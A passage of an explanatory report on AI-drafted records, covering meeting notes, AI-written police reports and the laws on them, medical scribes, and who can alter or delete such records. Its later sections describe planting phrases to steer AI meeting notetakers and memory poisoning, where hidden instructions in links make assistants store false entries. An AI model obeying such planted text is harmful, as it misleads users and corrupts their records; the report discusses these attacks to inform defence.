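| A wrong summary | 48% | 47.0% |

A correct summary raises the group's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and a wrong one lowers it by about 43. The summary must therefore be right about 87% of the time to leave the group no worse off (solving 0.960q + 0.470(1 − q) = 0.896 for q). For one person deciding alone, 80% would be enough. The group needs a more reliable summary because separate mistakes often cancel out in a vote, while a mistake in the summary affects everyone.

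The 0.4 is invented, and the threshold depends on it. If people adopted a correct summary 40% of the time but a wrong one only 20% of the time, because some of them noticed the error, the summary would need to be right only about 75% of the time. Good notes may well meet either threshold. In the study by Khairy and colleagues, the strongest assistant failed on about 5% of questions about meetings, even though the software was searching for its weak points. Notes could therefore make groups more accurate on average but much less accurate on the few points the notes get wrong.

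Agreement among colleagues also becomes weaker evidence once they have read the notes. Suppose an investigator in January thinks the line about March is as likely to be right as wrong, and then all three colleagues confirm it. If they have never read the notes, all three would confirm a correct line 51.2% of the time and a wrong one 0.8% of the time. Their agreement is 64 times as likely if the line is right, so the investigator can be about 98% sure of it. If they have read the notes, the figures are 68.1% and 14.1%. The ratio falls to 4.8, and she can be only about 83% sure.

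A single colleague who had never seen the notes would be four times as likely to confirm a correct line as a wrong one, so that colleague's confirmation would make the investigator 80% sure the line was correct. Under these assumptions, confirmation from three people who have read the notes is barely stronger evidence than confirmation from one who hasn't. If none of the three mentions an objection, that is also weak evidence that nobody raised one, since notes that omit an objection may make it harder for all of them to recall. Wright and colleagues advise police to ask witnesses whether they have talked to each other, and not to treat those who have as independent. The investigator has the same reason to ask colleagues whether they read the notes before answering.

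## Police reports, medical notes and care records drafted by AI

An officer who uses AI to draft a police report sees the incident, reads the software's account of it, and then signs that account as accurate. Reading the draft is part of the officer's job, so an investigator who receives the report doesn't need to ask whether the officer did so.

The police report is generally the only written record of an arrest or a car crash, according to *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. Officers who testify months or years later typically rely on it for the details. But plea bargains settle more than 95% of cases, the law professor Andrew Ferguson notes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, so nobody may ever check whether the report matched what happened. Prosecutors and judges still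 use the report to decide on charges, detention before trial and sentences.

### From a body camera to a signed report

The best-known product is Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon launched in April 2024. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, it used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, pieced together how officers use it from police documents and Axon's manuals, and published its findings in July 2025:

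1. The officer's body camera records the incident, and the software takes the audio but not the video.
2. A language model writes a narrative from what people said.
3. The draft contains bracketed gaps for things the audio can't supply. A sample in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* asks the officer to insert the reason for giving a driver a warning instead of a ticket.
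4. The officer fills in or deletes the gaps and corrects mistakes.
5. The officer signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that the edited text is consistent with the officer's recollection.
6. The officer copies the text into the department's own system.

Of the other products FAS describes, some start from typed facts, some interview the officer aloud, and some also analyse video.

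The fourth step matters most because officers are there to notice many things a microphone can't record. Draft One has no information about the smell of alcohol on a driver's breath unless somebody mentioned it. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an RTI International podcast for justice professionals, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn argues that body language is often more informative than words, especially when someone is lying.

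One clear advantage of audio is that the software works from people's actual words, provided it transcribed them correctly, whereas an officer writing a report at the end of a shift has to reconstruct what people said.

### A frog, a knife and a waistband

In January 2026, police in Heber City, Utah, described an AI-drafted report in which an officer had turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. A sergeant said this was when the department learned the importance of correcting AI-generated reports, according to SmarterArticles' anonymous blog post *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026).

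The frog error was harmless because nobody would sign a report that contained it. But if the film had been a crime drama, the draft might have included a threat that no one at the scene had made. SmarterArticles gives the example of a suspect who "reached toward" his waistband and one who "reached into" it. Either phrase would look normal in a report, but the first could describe a man adjusting his belt, while the second suggests he was going for a gun.

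FAS reports that in 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used three kinds of AI technology to produce police reports. In one assault case, the information given to the AI stated that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, but not why. The finished report stated that the victim had refused to go, which a defence lawyer could use to suggest that the injuries were minor.

The researchers then tested whether experienced police officers catch such mistakes by asking them to correct prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. They were taking part in a university exercise and had no training in editing AI text, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also hadn't witnessed the incidents. An officer who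 was there should more easily notice that the knife was invented, unless the draft has already affected their memory.

Even an immaterial error can damage a case. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, described an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. An officer who swears that such a report is accurate has certified something false, which defence lawyers can bring up for years. The office decided not to accept any narratives written with AI.

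The harm also depends on who is misdescribed. According to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI tools that analyse police footage, the worst errors for a suspect would be an invented act of aggression or a threat that someone else made, and the worst for an officer would be an unsupported description of force. On audio of shouting or crowds, as at a protest, the tools' scores for identifying events fell to between 37.8 and 49.7, where 100 would mean no missed or invented events. Most of the footage came from news outlets, which had often trimmed it, so the scores are only a rough guide to how the tools would perform in police use.

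### Reading the draft before writing anything down

Under the acknowledgement in Draft One, officers are to make the text consistent with what they remember. But they have already read the draft by then, and decades of research on the misinformation effect suggest that a wrong detail there could alter what they report. An officer who comes to remember a knife because the draft wrongly put one in the suspect's hand can sign sincerely.

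A second worry is that people will forget more. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, argues in the RTI podcast that writing is a way of thinking, and that an officer who reviews a report instead of writing it will probably recall less a year later. Former colleagues call Adams about incidents he attended but never wrote up, and he doesn't remember them at all. He is judging from experience, and no trial of police software appears to have tested what officers remembered later.

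The most direct evidence on the first worry comes from *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained misinformation, then took memory tests and rated their impressions of what had happened.

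The researchers also tried two safeguards: having people look for errors while they read the report, and having them watch the body-camera footage.

Misinformation significantly impaired participants' memory of the incident. It also changed their impressions, especially among those who identified strongly with the police. This matters because a false detail can affect a case even if no one repeats it. A prosecutor who forgets the exact wording may still think the suspect was dangerous.

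Both safeguards helped. The published paper calls them "largely effective", while a conference abstract by the same team, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes "partial protection". Both descriptions fit if the safeguards removed most, but not all, of the effect. A department that adopted them should still expect some false details to get through.

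The participants had read about the incident rather than lived through it, so they were more like a supervisor, a prosecutor or a juror than the officer at the scene. An officer's memory of a violent call is probably stronger than a day-old memory of a written summary. But an officer may attend six calls in a shift and confuse one with another, and has a professional interest in a report that justifies what the police did.

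Each safeguard has a practical weakness too. Looking for errors requires the reader to stay suspicious of a tool that is usually right, and Quinn warns that people are vigilant with a new tool and then become complacent. Watching the footage takes at least as long as the events it shows. The camera also records things the officer didn't see and misses things the officer did, so footage can correct a report's account of what happened but not its account of what the officer believed.

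The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) seems to overstate the problem when it calls the contamination of officers' memories "not even theoretically solvable". Officers could write or dictate their own account before opening the AI draft, which would at least preserve what they remembered beforehand. The research on early witness questionnaires supports this. Adams similarly recommends that officers begin with their own notes or spoken words, let the software put them in order, and then edit every sentence. FAS advises departments to decide whether officers may see AI text before recording their observations. One objection is that an officer who does all this has nearly written the report already.

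### Careful review takes time

Police departments buy these tools mainly to save time. Axon advertised a statement from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One had cut time spent writing reports by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, the figure came from officers' own estimates.

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man's hand*, ran a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to test whether the tool saved time. They compared when officers started and filed their reports, and found no meaningful saving. When the researchers later asked, about half of the officers said the tool had saved them time. Officers there had to remove irrelevant material, fix inaccuracies and add important facts, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*.

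Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts cut into the time saved by generating them, as Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* reports.

The lack of time savings may be good for accuracy, because it suggests that these officers were checking the drafts. If a report normally took 30 minutes and software cut that by 82%, the officer would have less than five and a half minutes to generate the draft, read it, fill in the gaps and correct the mistakes, with no time to watch ten minutes of footage. A department probably can't have both a large time saving and a thorough review until the drafts need much less correction. FAS notes that savings could vary a lot between departments and types of incident, so a routine traffic report may be a better candidate than an assault report.

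The evidence on quality is mixed. In a newer study, Adams and colleagues asked 92 senior officers, who averaged about 22 years' experience of approving reports, to rate 80 police reports without telling them which 20 had come from Draft One. The officers did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The AI-assisted reports were no better in overall quality, used longer words and were harder to read.

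The accuracy result deserves some caution because the reviewers judged how accurate the reports seemed, not how well they matched the incidents. Accuracy was also one of five qualities they rated, and its difference had a p-value of 0.038. If AI made no difference to any of the five and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would still be about 18%.

Axon's *Draft One*, a summary of the company's own double-blind study, is more favourable. Twenty-four experts rated Draft One narratives significantly better than officers' own on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon has an interest in the outcome, but its result and that of Adams and colleagues can both be right, because Axon's summary doesn't include accuracy among the qualities rated. A report can be coherent and use the right terms but still name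 the wrong person as holding a knife.

### Whether anyone keeps the first draft

EFF found that Draft One didn't save the drafts it generated. Once an officer copied the text and closed the window, the draft was gone, along with any record of which sentences the officer had changed. If the signed report contained a false statement, no one could check the draft to find out where the statement came from.

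An Axon product manager explained this choice at a public discussion, saying "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Prosecutors generally have to give relevant material to the defence, and a stored draft would be one more document to disclose. Another Axon executive argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version.

The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since officers have always revised their reports and may delete a sentence only to reword it. But EFF has the better argument, which is that a word processor contains one author's work, whereas a Draft One report combines text from Axon's software with text from the officer. An officer can usually explain why she deleted her own sentence, but if she leaves in one that the software invented, only the draft can show that she didn't write it. Keeping drafts would let honest officers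 prove that a false detail was the software's mistake, and would make it harder for dishonest ones to blame the software for false details they added themselves.

Axon has promoted an audit log as its main transparency measure. EFF found that the log showed when an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the draft contained. Some departments couldn't list which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for such reports. By contrast, the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which put a disclosure in every such report, searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 from about four months.

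Axon had more information about AI-assisted reports than its customers did. When a Colorado department struggled to find its own, the company said it tracked them internally and supplied the data. Axon had also told that department about a bug that let officers bypass the features meant to stop them from submitting unread drafts, which had happened at least three times.

In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, published by the ACLU, Stanley (2026) warns that companies selling report-writing software may also sell other police technology, which gives them an interest in how reports describe it. The argument is about incentives, and without saved drafts an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a vendor had acted on them.

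### What Utah and California require

According to FAS, two American states, Utah and California, have laws on AI-written police reports. The requirements below come from Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which contains the law passed as SB 524.

| | Utah, from May 2025 | California, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content | A set statement that AI wrote all or part of the report, and the name of every AI program used |
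| What the officer certifies | That they have read and reviewed the report for accuracy | That they have reviewed it and that the facts are true and correct |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | The agency must keep it for as long as the final report |
| Audit trail | None | Who used the AI, and which footage it drew on |

Utah's law lets a defendant know that AI was involved but provides no way to find out what it contributed. California's law lets a lawyer compare the first draft with the signed report line by line. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and their director argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. EFF, which also supported the bill, had pointed out that Draft One could not comply as it was then designed.

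California's law requires the audit trail to include only the user's identity and the footage, although FAS describes it as a trail of later changes. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments narrowed this requirement before the bill passed. The duty to keep a draft also covers only the first one. If an officer generated three drafts and worked from the third, the saved draft could differ from the final report in ways unrelated to the officer's edits.

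The definition of AI may leave another gap. It refers to systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so on a strict reading it might not cover an officer who typed a few facts into an ordinary chatbot. FAS mentions a federal immigration agent who used ChatGPT for reports, and a judge suggested this might explain why the reports were inaccurate.

Under one clause, which favours the police, a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This presumably stops a defence lawyer from presenting an AI mistake that the officer caught and deleted as the officer's own claim, which seems fair.

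*From Weapons to Events* lists what a defendant must know to contest an AI-generated claim: that AI generated it, which part of which recording it is based on, which version of the model produced it and what the output log contains, and how often the software is wrong in similar conditions. California's law provides the first and part of the second. It doesn't require the agency to link a sentence to a moment in the footage, or require anyone to measure error rates.

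Attempts to go further have had little success. A 2026 Utah bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, would have made agencies publish their AI policies. It passed the state senate 28–0, but the house struck its enacting clause in March, according to FastDemocracy, so it did not become law. In Wyoming, three police departments were testing AI for reports or evidence in August 2026. No law there specifically requires disclosure or the keeping of drafts, according to local reporting relayed by SmarterArticles.

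### A disclosure that left a court unsure

Two cases in Arizona show why a disclaimer alone may not satisfy anyone. In October 2026 a state trooper arrested a man on suspicion of drink-driving. The trooper's report described a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, a smell of alcohol and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. It ended with a note that a product called Truleo AI had helped generate it and that all the facts came "solely" from the officer's account (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

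Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, released the man, saying the court could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations and so could not determine whether there was probable cause. The ruling did not end the case, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). A lawyer for the state police said policy requires troopers to check every draft against body-camera footage and a supervisor to review the report.

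The trooper very likely supplied the detail about the smell of alcohol, since no software could have detected it. But the disclosure covered the whole report and didn't separate the trooper's observations from the software's wording, so the court had reason to doubt every sentence and no way to resolve that doubt. A saved draft or the trooper's original input would have helped much more than a longer disclaimer.

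In the second case, police in the town of Gilbert used Draft One to write a report on a domestic dispute. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, mainly because the narrative described no specific threats. He allowed the lesser charges but noted that the evidence carried limited weight because the report gave little information about how much the AI had contributed.

*MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that county prosecutors had already sent police suggested wording, which ABC15 obtained. The template, described in The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), has officers state that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from their own investigation. That could be true of software that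 tidies up an officer's notes, but it would be hard to reconcile with Draft One, which composes the narrative from the audio before the officer has written anything. An officer who pasted in the template without thinking could sign a false statement about how the report was made.

Rulings like the first also give departments a reason to disclose less where the law allows it. Ferguson cites an investigation that found police in Lafayette and Fort Collins deliberately turning off the software's disclosure setting. Elsewhere, officers pasted AI text into reports they presented as entirely their own.

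### Medical notes and care records

AI scribes draft notes for doctors much as Draft One drafts reports for police. A microphone records the appointment, software transcribes it, and a language model writes a note under the usual headings, such as symptoms, examination and plan. The doctor edits and signs the note, which then goes into the patient's record. Like Draft One, a scribe that works from audio can only use what somebody said aloud, so a doctor who feels a lump but doesn't mention it has to add it to the note by hand.

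The evidence on time saved is a little more encouraging for doctors than for police. A 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which Adams summarises in the ACLU's article, found that scribes saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, or just under 3%. Doctors did no less work after hours, and they had opted in to the study, so they may have been keener on the technology than most. The saving is still welcome in a crowded clinic, and the figure doesn't measure whether doctors found it easier to pay attention to the patient. But it is far too small to suggest that scribes leave doctors much time to check the notes.

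Errors in medical notes can do harm in a different way, by misleading a doctor who has never met the patient. In an invented example, a patient says, "I stopped taking the blood thinner in March," and the note lists the blood thinner among her current medicines. Her doctor knows what she meant and may skim past the mistake. Six months later, a surgeon reads the note and postpones her operation. Leaving out a drug she does take could be more dangerous and harder to notice. A later doctor can usually check the record with the patient, who has good reason to want it right. Policing often lacks this safeguard, and in medicine it works less well for patients who are unconscious, confused or very young.

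For social work, the closest evidence comes from a police force, whose officers also write up long conversations about people's private lives. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England piloted software that turned video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into summaries and formal witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that statements generated by the first version of the tool were on average less readable than those written by officers. The evaluation also covered hallucinations, or invented content. According to Adams, the same evaluators found that the software added 18.5 minutes to each incident.

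The force has since stopped using an AI tool that transcribed calls and drafted reports, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). The paper notes that transcription can get worse when a speaker has an unfamiliar accent or is crying, and that an officer is unlikely to remember a whole conversation well enough to correct the transcript. Replaying the audio would solve this but takes a long time. A social worker would have much the same difficulty correcting the transcript of an hour spent with a distressed parent.

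Witness statements carry an additional risk because they are written as the witness's own words. A frightened victim who reads a fluent statement in her own name might accept its mistakes and come to remember them as true, as some people did in the memory-blindness experiments. If she later contradicts the statement in court, the defence can present the software's mistake as a change in her story. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that additions and omissions could weaken a strong case or strengthen a weak one. It also notes that people leave things out without AI, and that using a tool might make them more alert to omissions.

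Care records can also be biased in what they emphasize, which a signature doesn't address. Some summaries in Rickman's study played down women's health problems, but a social worker who checked one would probably find nothing false and could sign it in good faith.

### What a signature can guarantee

A signature identifies who is responsible for a record, so a court or manager knows whom to question. Signers may read more carefully because they could be questioned. But a signature doesn't show that the signer noticed every error, and it can't restore a memory that the draft has already changed.

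Suppose, using invented figures, that one draft in ten contains a plausible and important error and that officers catch 70% of these errors. Of 3,000 reports, about as many as Palm Beach County found, 300 would start with such an error and 90 would still have one after review. All 3,000 would carry the same signed statement, so a judge reading one could not tell whether it was among the 90.

A supervisor's approval is a weaker check on accuracy than it seems. The supervisor usually wasn't at the scene, and can spot a missing date or an absurd detail such as a frog, but can't spot an invented knife without watching the footage. Experienced reviewers in the study by Adams and colleagues sensed that AI-assisted reports were less accurate on average, but couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted.

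Quinn's worst case is an officer who answers under cross-examination, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." That answer would probably destroy the officer's credibility, but it would be honest. An officer who had relied on the report for months to refresh her memory, and then insisted that every word was hers, might be just as sincere and harder to correct.

Departments can measure how well officers check AI-drafted reports before signing them. According to FAS, police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with video. Another method is to plant errors in drafts and count how many of them officers remove. An Axon product already does this, although FAS suspects that the planted errors are too unlike the mistakes AI makes. Deleting an absurd sentence shows that an officer read the draft, but not that she would have noticed a subtler error,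 such as "into" in place of "toward".

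## Who can shape, correct or delete the record

Approving a record doesn't give anyone control over it. Even if all six colleagues read and accepted the notes of the September meeting, an administrator they have never met could still delete the transcript the notes were based on. One of the six could also have influenced the notes before the software wrote them.

### People in the meeting

In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) predict that people in meetings will start talking to the AI notetaker as well as to their colleagues. Evron and Schneier call this AI summarization optimization, after search-engine optimisation, which means writing web pages to rank higher in search results. Someone who wants a point in the notes might call it a "key takeaway", because many notetakers include a section with that heading. They might also keep the point short, repeat it,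 and make it early in the meeting or when the subject changes.

At the October meeting about the payment supplier, the manager could end the discussion by saying, "Key takeaway: everyone's comfortable with the cheaper supplier." The lawyer isn't comfortable, but the manager's sentence could be copied into the notes unchanged.

Evron and Schneier support their argument with research on how models weigh text, but they did not test whether such phrases work in a real meeting. The evidence on timing is better. For *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), Cunningham, Cross and Greene had five models summarise debates in the European Parliament, and the summaries systematically left out speeches from the middle. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results did, so a vendor can reduce the advantage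 of speaking first. But the summaries were still less faithful to people who spoke languages other than English, and they still represented left-of-centre parties more accurately.

The effect of timing may be small in other material. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of product reviews and news content with each part of the source. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. The beginning led by at least 5% in only about 4% to 8% of cases. A gap this small is probably not worth planning a meeting around, but an average can hide the loss of a single objection.

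The number of people who share a view also matters. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions and found that AI summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. If the lawyer is the only one to object, she may start at a disadvantage. Saying "Key risk: this contract has no exit clause" would be a sensible way for her to get a true and important point into the notes. The manager's sentence is a problem because it misdescribes what her colleagues think, not because she chose it with the software in mind.

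People who write minutes have always had this kind of power. Rowe, in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, points out that whoever takes and shares the notes controls the story of the meeting. A secretary who favoured the manager could slant the minutes alone afterwards. That could do more damage than a phrase the manager chooses to influence an AI summary, which she has to say in front of people who can object. But Rowe also thinks automation makes the power harder to see and easier to use in every meeting. Colleagues know whom to complain to about a secretary's minutes, but they may mistake the manager's influence on an AI summary for the software's neutral judgement.

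Evron and Schneier expect colleagues to disapprove of obvious attempts to influence the notes, companies to audit their notes, and vendors to make their software give less weight to repetition and stock phrases. That last change could also affect sincere statements, since software that discounts the phrase "key risk" would discount the lawyer's warning too.

In Microsoft Teams, the person who organises a meeting can choose who opens the recording, transcript and AI recap, according to Microsoft. By default, everyone invited can open them. The organiser can also delete the transcript, and after a change Microsoft announced, deleting it from the Teams app removes both stored copies. If the manager organised the October meeting, she can delete the best evidence of what she said in it.

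### Outsiders

An assistant often reads web pages, emails and documents for its user, and it may mistake text in them for the user's instructions. An outsider can exploit this by hiding an instruction to remember a false claim, which the assistant may then store as if the user had asked it to. Security researchers call this attack memory poisoning.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to promote themselves through links that change what an AI assistant remembers. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links in email traffic and identified 50 different attempts by 31 companies, typically to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products.

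Microsoft did not report how many of these attempts succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft sells security software, which gives it a reason to emphasise the threat, but it also makes one of the assistants the companies targeted.

The entries in Microsoft's examples were advertising. An invented fact about the past, such as "User has already approved the supplier's contract", would be worse for an assistant that keeps records, and its wording would not distinguish it from a genuine entry.

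Vendors can filter out known patterns and keep outside text separate from the user's own instructions. Microsoft advises users to review their stored memories, delete entries they don't remember creating, and ask the assistant to explain suspicious recommendations. Reviewing the list should catch an unfamiliar company, but the memory-blindness experiments suggest it is less reliable for catching a plausible statement about the user's own work.

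### Employers

At work, the employer usually has more control over an assistant's memory than the employee does. Microsoft says Copilot stores its memory of an employee in a hidden folder in her mailbox, and that administrators can search, export and delete it. They can also find her temporary chats, but they can't restrict what kinds of information Copilot saves.

Microsoft also states on its help page that Purview, its auditing system, does not log actions on Copilot's memory. If a memory entry about the launch date changed in December, an investigator in January might not find out when or why. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) said it was developing a feature that would preserve earlier versions of these entries, with release planned for September.

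Employers can also remove stored material, or cut off access to it, with settings that look purely administrative. The table draws on the Copilot page and two OpenAI pages, *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* and *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*.

| What the employer does | What happens to the stored material |
|---|---|
| Turns off memory in ChatGPT Business | OpenAI deletes employees' saved memories |
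| Removes an employee from ChatGPT Business | She loses access at once, but OpenAI keeps her chats indefinitely |
| Removes an employee from ChatGPT Enterprise | She loses access at once, and OpenAI keeps her chats for as long as the employer's policy specifies |
| Turns off personalisation in Copilot | Copilot stops using saved memories but keeps them, and deletes details inferred from chats after 30 days |

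An employee can also hand over more than she intended. If she merges her personal ChatGPT account into the company's workspace, her memories move there and OpenAI permanently deletes the personal account. Other members can't see her memories, but if the company later removes her, she loses access to her private conversations along with her work.

Retention periods probably matter more than deliberate deletion. Microsoft says Teams recordings and transcripts expire after 120 days by default, though administrators can set any period from one to 99,999 days, or no limit. If the September meeting took place on the 15th, its transcript would expire on 13 January. It would then usually stay in a recycle bin for 93 days, until mid-April. A colleague who asks in late January about the launch date might find no transcript, and by the time a March launch has failed, the company could have only weeks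 left to recover the transcript.

An organisation can have legitimate reasons for a short retention period. Transcripts can leak, and European data-protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. But if a company keeps the default, Microsoft decides how long its staff can consult the transcript when they dispute what happened in a meeting.

### Vendors

The vendor decides which settings exist and can change them. In September 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Transcription Behavior Changing for Teams Meetings* reported that meetings with Copilot turned on would no longer produce a transcript under the default policy. Microsoft gave no reason, but the site guessed that the company wanted to stop Copilot from repeating what people had said in meetings when answering later questions.

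A year later Microsoft went further, describing to administrators an AI recap that works without saving any transcript or recording (Microsoft, 2026). By early November it listed the feature as launched (Microsoft, 2026). The summary is kept in the organiser's online storage for 120 days by default, but the organiser can delete it sooner.

Microsoft intends the feature for organisations whose policies limit or forbid keeping transcripts. Such policies can be reasonable, because a searchable record of every remark may make people afraid to speak frankly. However, the feature leaves no original to check the recap against. Anyone who disputes a recap that records an agreement to launch in March can rely only on people's memories and notes.

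Once the software no longer has the words it summarised, colleagues can't check an AI recap against them or usefully ask the software what was said. Minutes that a person takes at an unrecorded meeting can't be checked against the original words either, but colleagues can ask the secretary what she heard and why she wrote "agreed".

Vendors also change how personal memory works. For example, Anthropic replaced a daily summary with files that remain after the chats they came from are deleted. What a user learned last year about deleting a chat may no longer be true.

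### Courts and public archives

A court can stop a vendor from deleting records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build AI systems, and other publishers joined. The plaintiffs complained that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its ChatGPT output logs since December 2023, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

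OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep them for users of its free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not for Enterprise and Edu customers, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The company called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users.

When a user deleted a chat, it still disappeared from her account, and only a small legal and security team at OpenAI could open the copy preserved under the order. She couldn't use that copy to check her own past, and she lost the privacy she expected from deleting the chat.

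The two sides then agreed to end the arrangement, and on 9 October 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York recorded the terms in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs had ended on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were. So if a user in Chicago and one in Paris had each deleted a chat in July, OpenAI would still have to keep the Chicago chat but usually not the Paris one.

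District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, finding that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing copyrighted text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). That July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

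Public bodies have a duty to keep records even when nobody is suing them. The US National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) applies that duty to AI. An AI meeting summary is probably a federal record if staff circulate it or use it as the official account of the meeting. Notes that an employee keeps to refresh her own memory and doesn't share are probably not, but they can become a record if she forwards them.

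A federal agency may destroy its records only under an approved schedule. One such schedule lets it discard an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. A transcript used to write minutes seems to fit that description. If so, an agency could keep minutes that say "The team agreed to launch in March" and lawfully destroy a transcript that contradicts them. The National Archives and Records Administration doesn't discuss this case, but it reminds agencies that they must document important meetings and substantive decisions reached orally. That is a reason to keep the transcript at least until people who were there have checked the minutes.

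Australian guidance focuses more on the material behind a summary. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* asks agencies to consider the risks when they decide which AI outputs and related prompts, inputs and sources to keep. It warns that AI systems generally lack the functions of a proper recordkeeping system, so an agency shouldn't assume that a summary is safe in the chatbot.

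### The person the record describes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights over information about them even if someone else wrote it. They can ask an organisation for a copy, have inaccurate data corrected, and in some circumstances have data erased. Britain has a very similar law. If the invented company were in Dublin, the lawyer could use these rights over the meeting notes, the transcript and whatever the company's assistants had stored about her.

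Global Relay's *Is AI transcription a DSAR time-bomb?* warns businesses that AI transcription could make requests for copies harder to manage. For the lawyer, the same transcripts may be the only evidence that she objected to the contract.

Some of the information about the lawyer may be in places she can't see. *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, itelio's copy of a Microsoft notice, says Copilot can summarise a user's existing communications to personalise its replies. Her manager's Copilot could therefore store statements about her in the manager's mailbox. If she asks for her data, an administrator could find them, but only if the company thinks to look there. She has even less recourse if the manager complains about her to a personal chatbot at home, because the GDPR doesn't apply to what individuals do for purely personal purposes. The chatbot's vendor still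 has duties, but it may be unable to tell which mentions of "my colleague" in its users' memories refer to her.

The right to erasure also doesn't cover data that European or national law requires an organisation to keep, or that the organisation needs for a legal claim. An American court order doesn't automatically count as such a requirement, which may be one reason the OpenAI settlement treated European chats differently.

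The right to correction covers inaccurate data, and what counts as inaccurate depends on what the record is for. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice decided that a candidate's exam answers were his personal data, but that he couldn't use data-protection law to correct wrong answers afterwards, because the script was meant to show what he knew on the day. Minutes similarly show what people said at a meeting, including things they later regret.

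### A disputed line in the minutes

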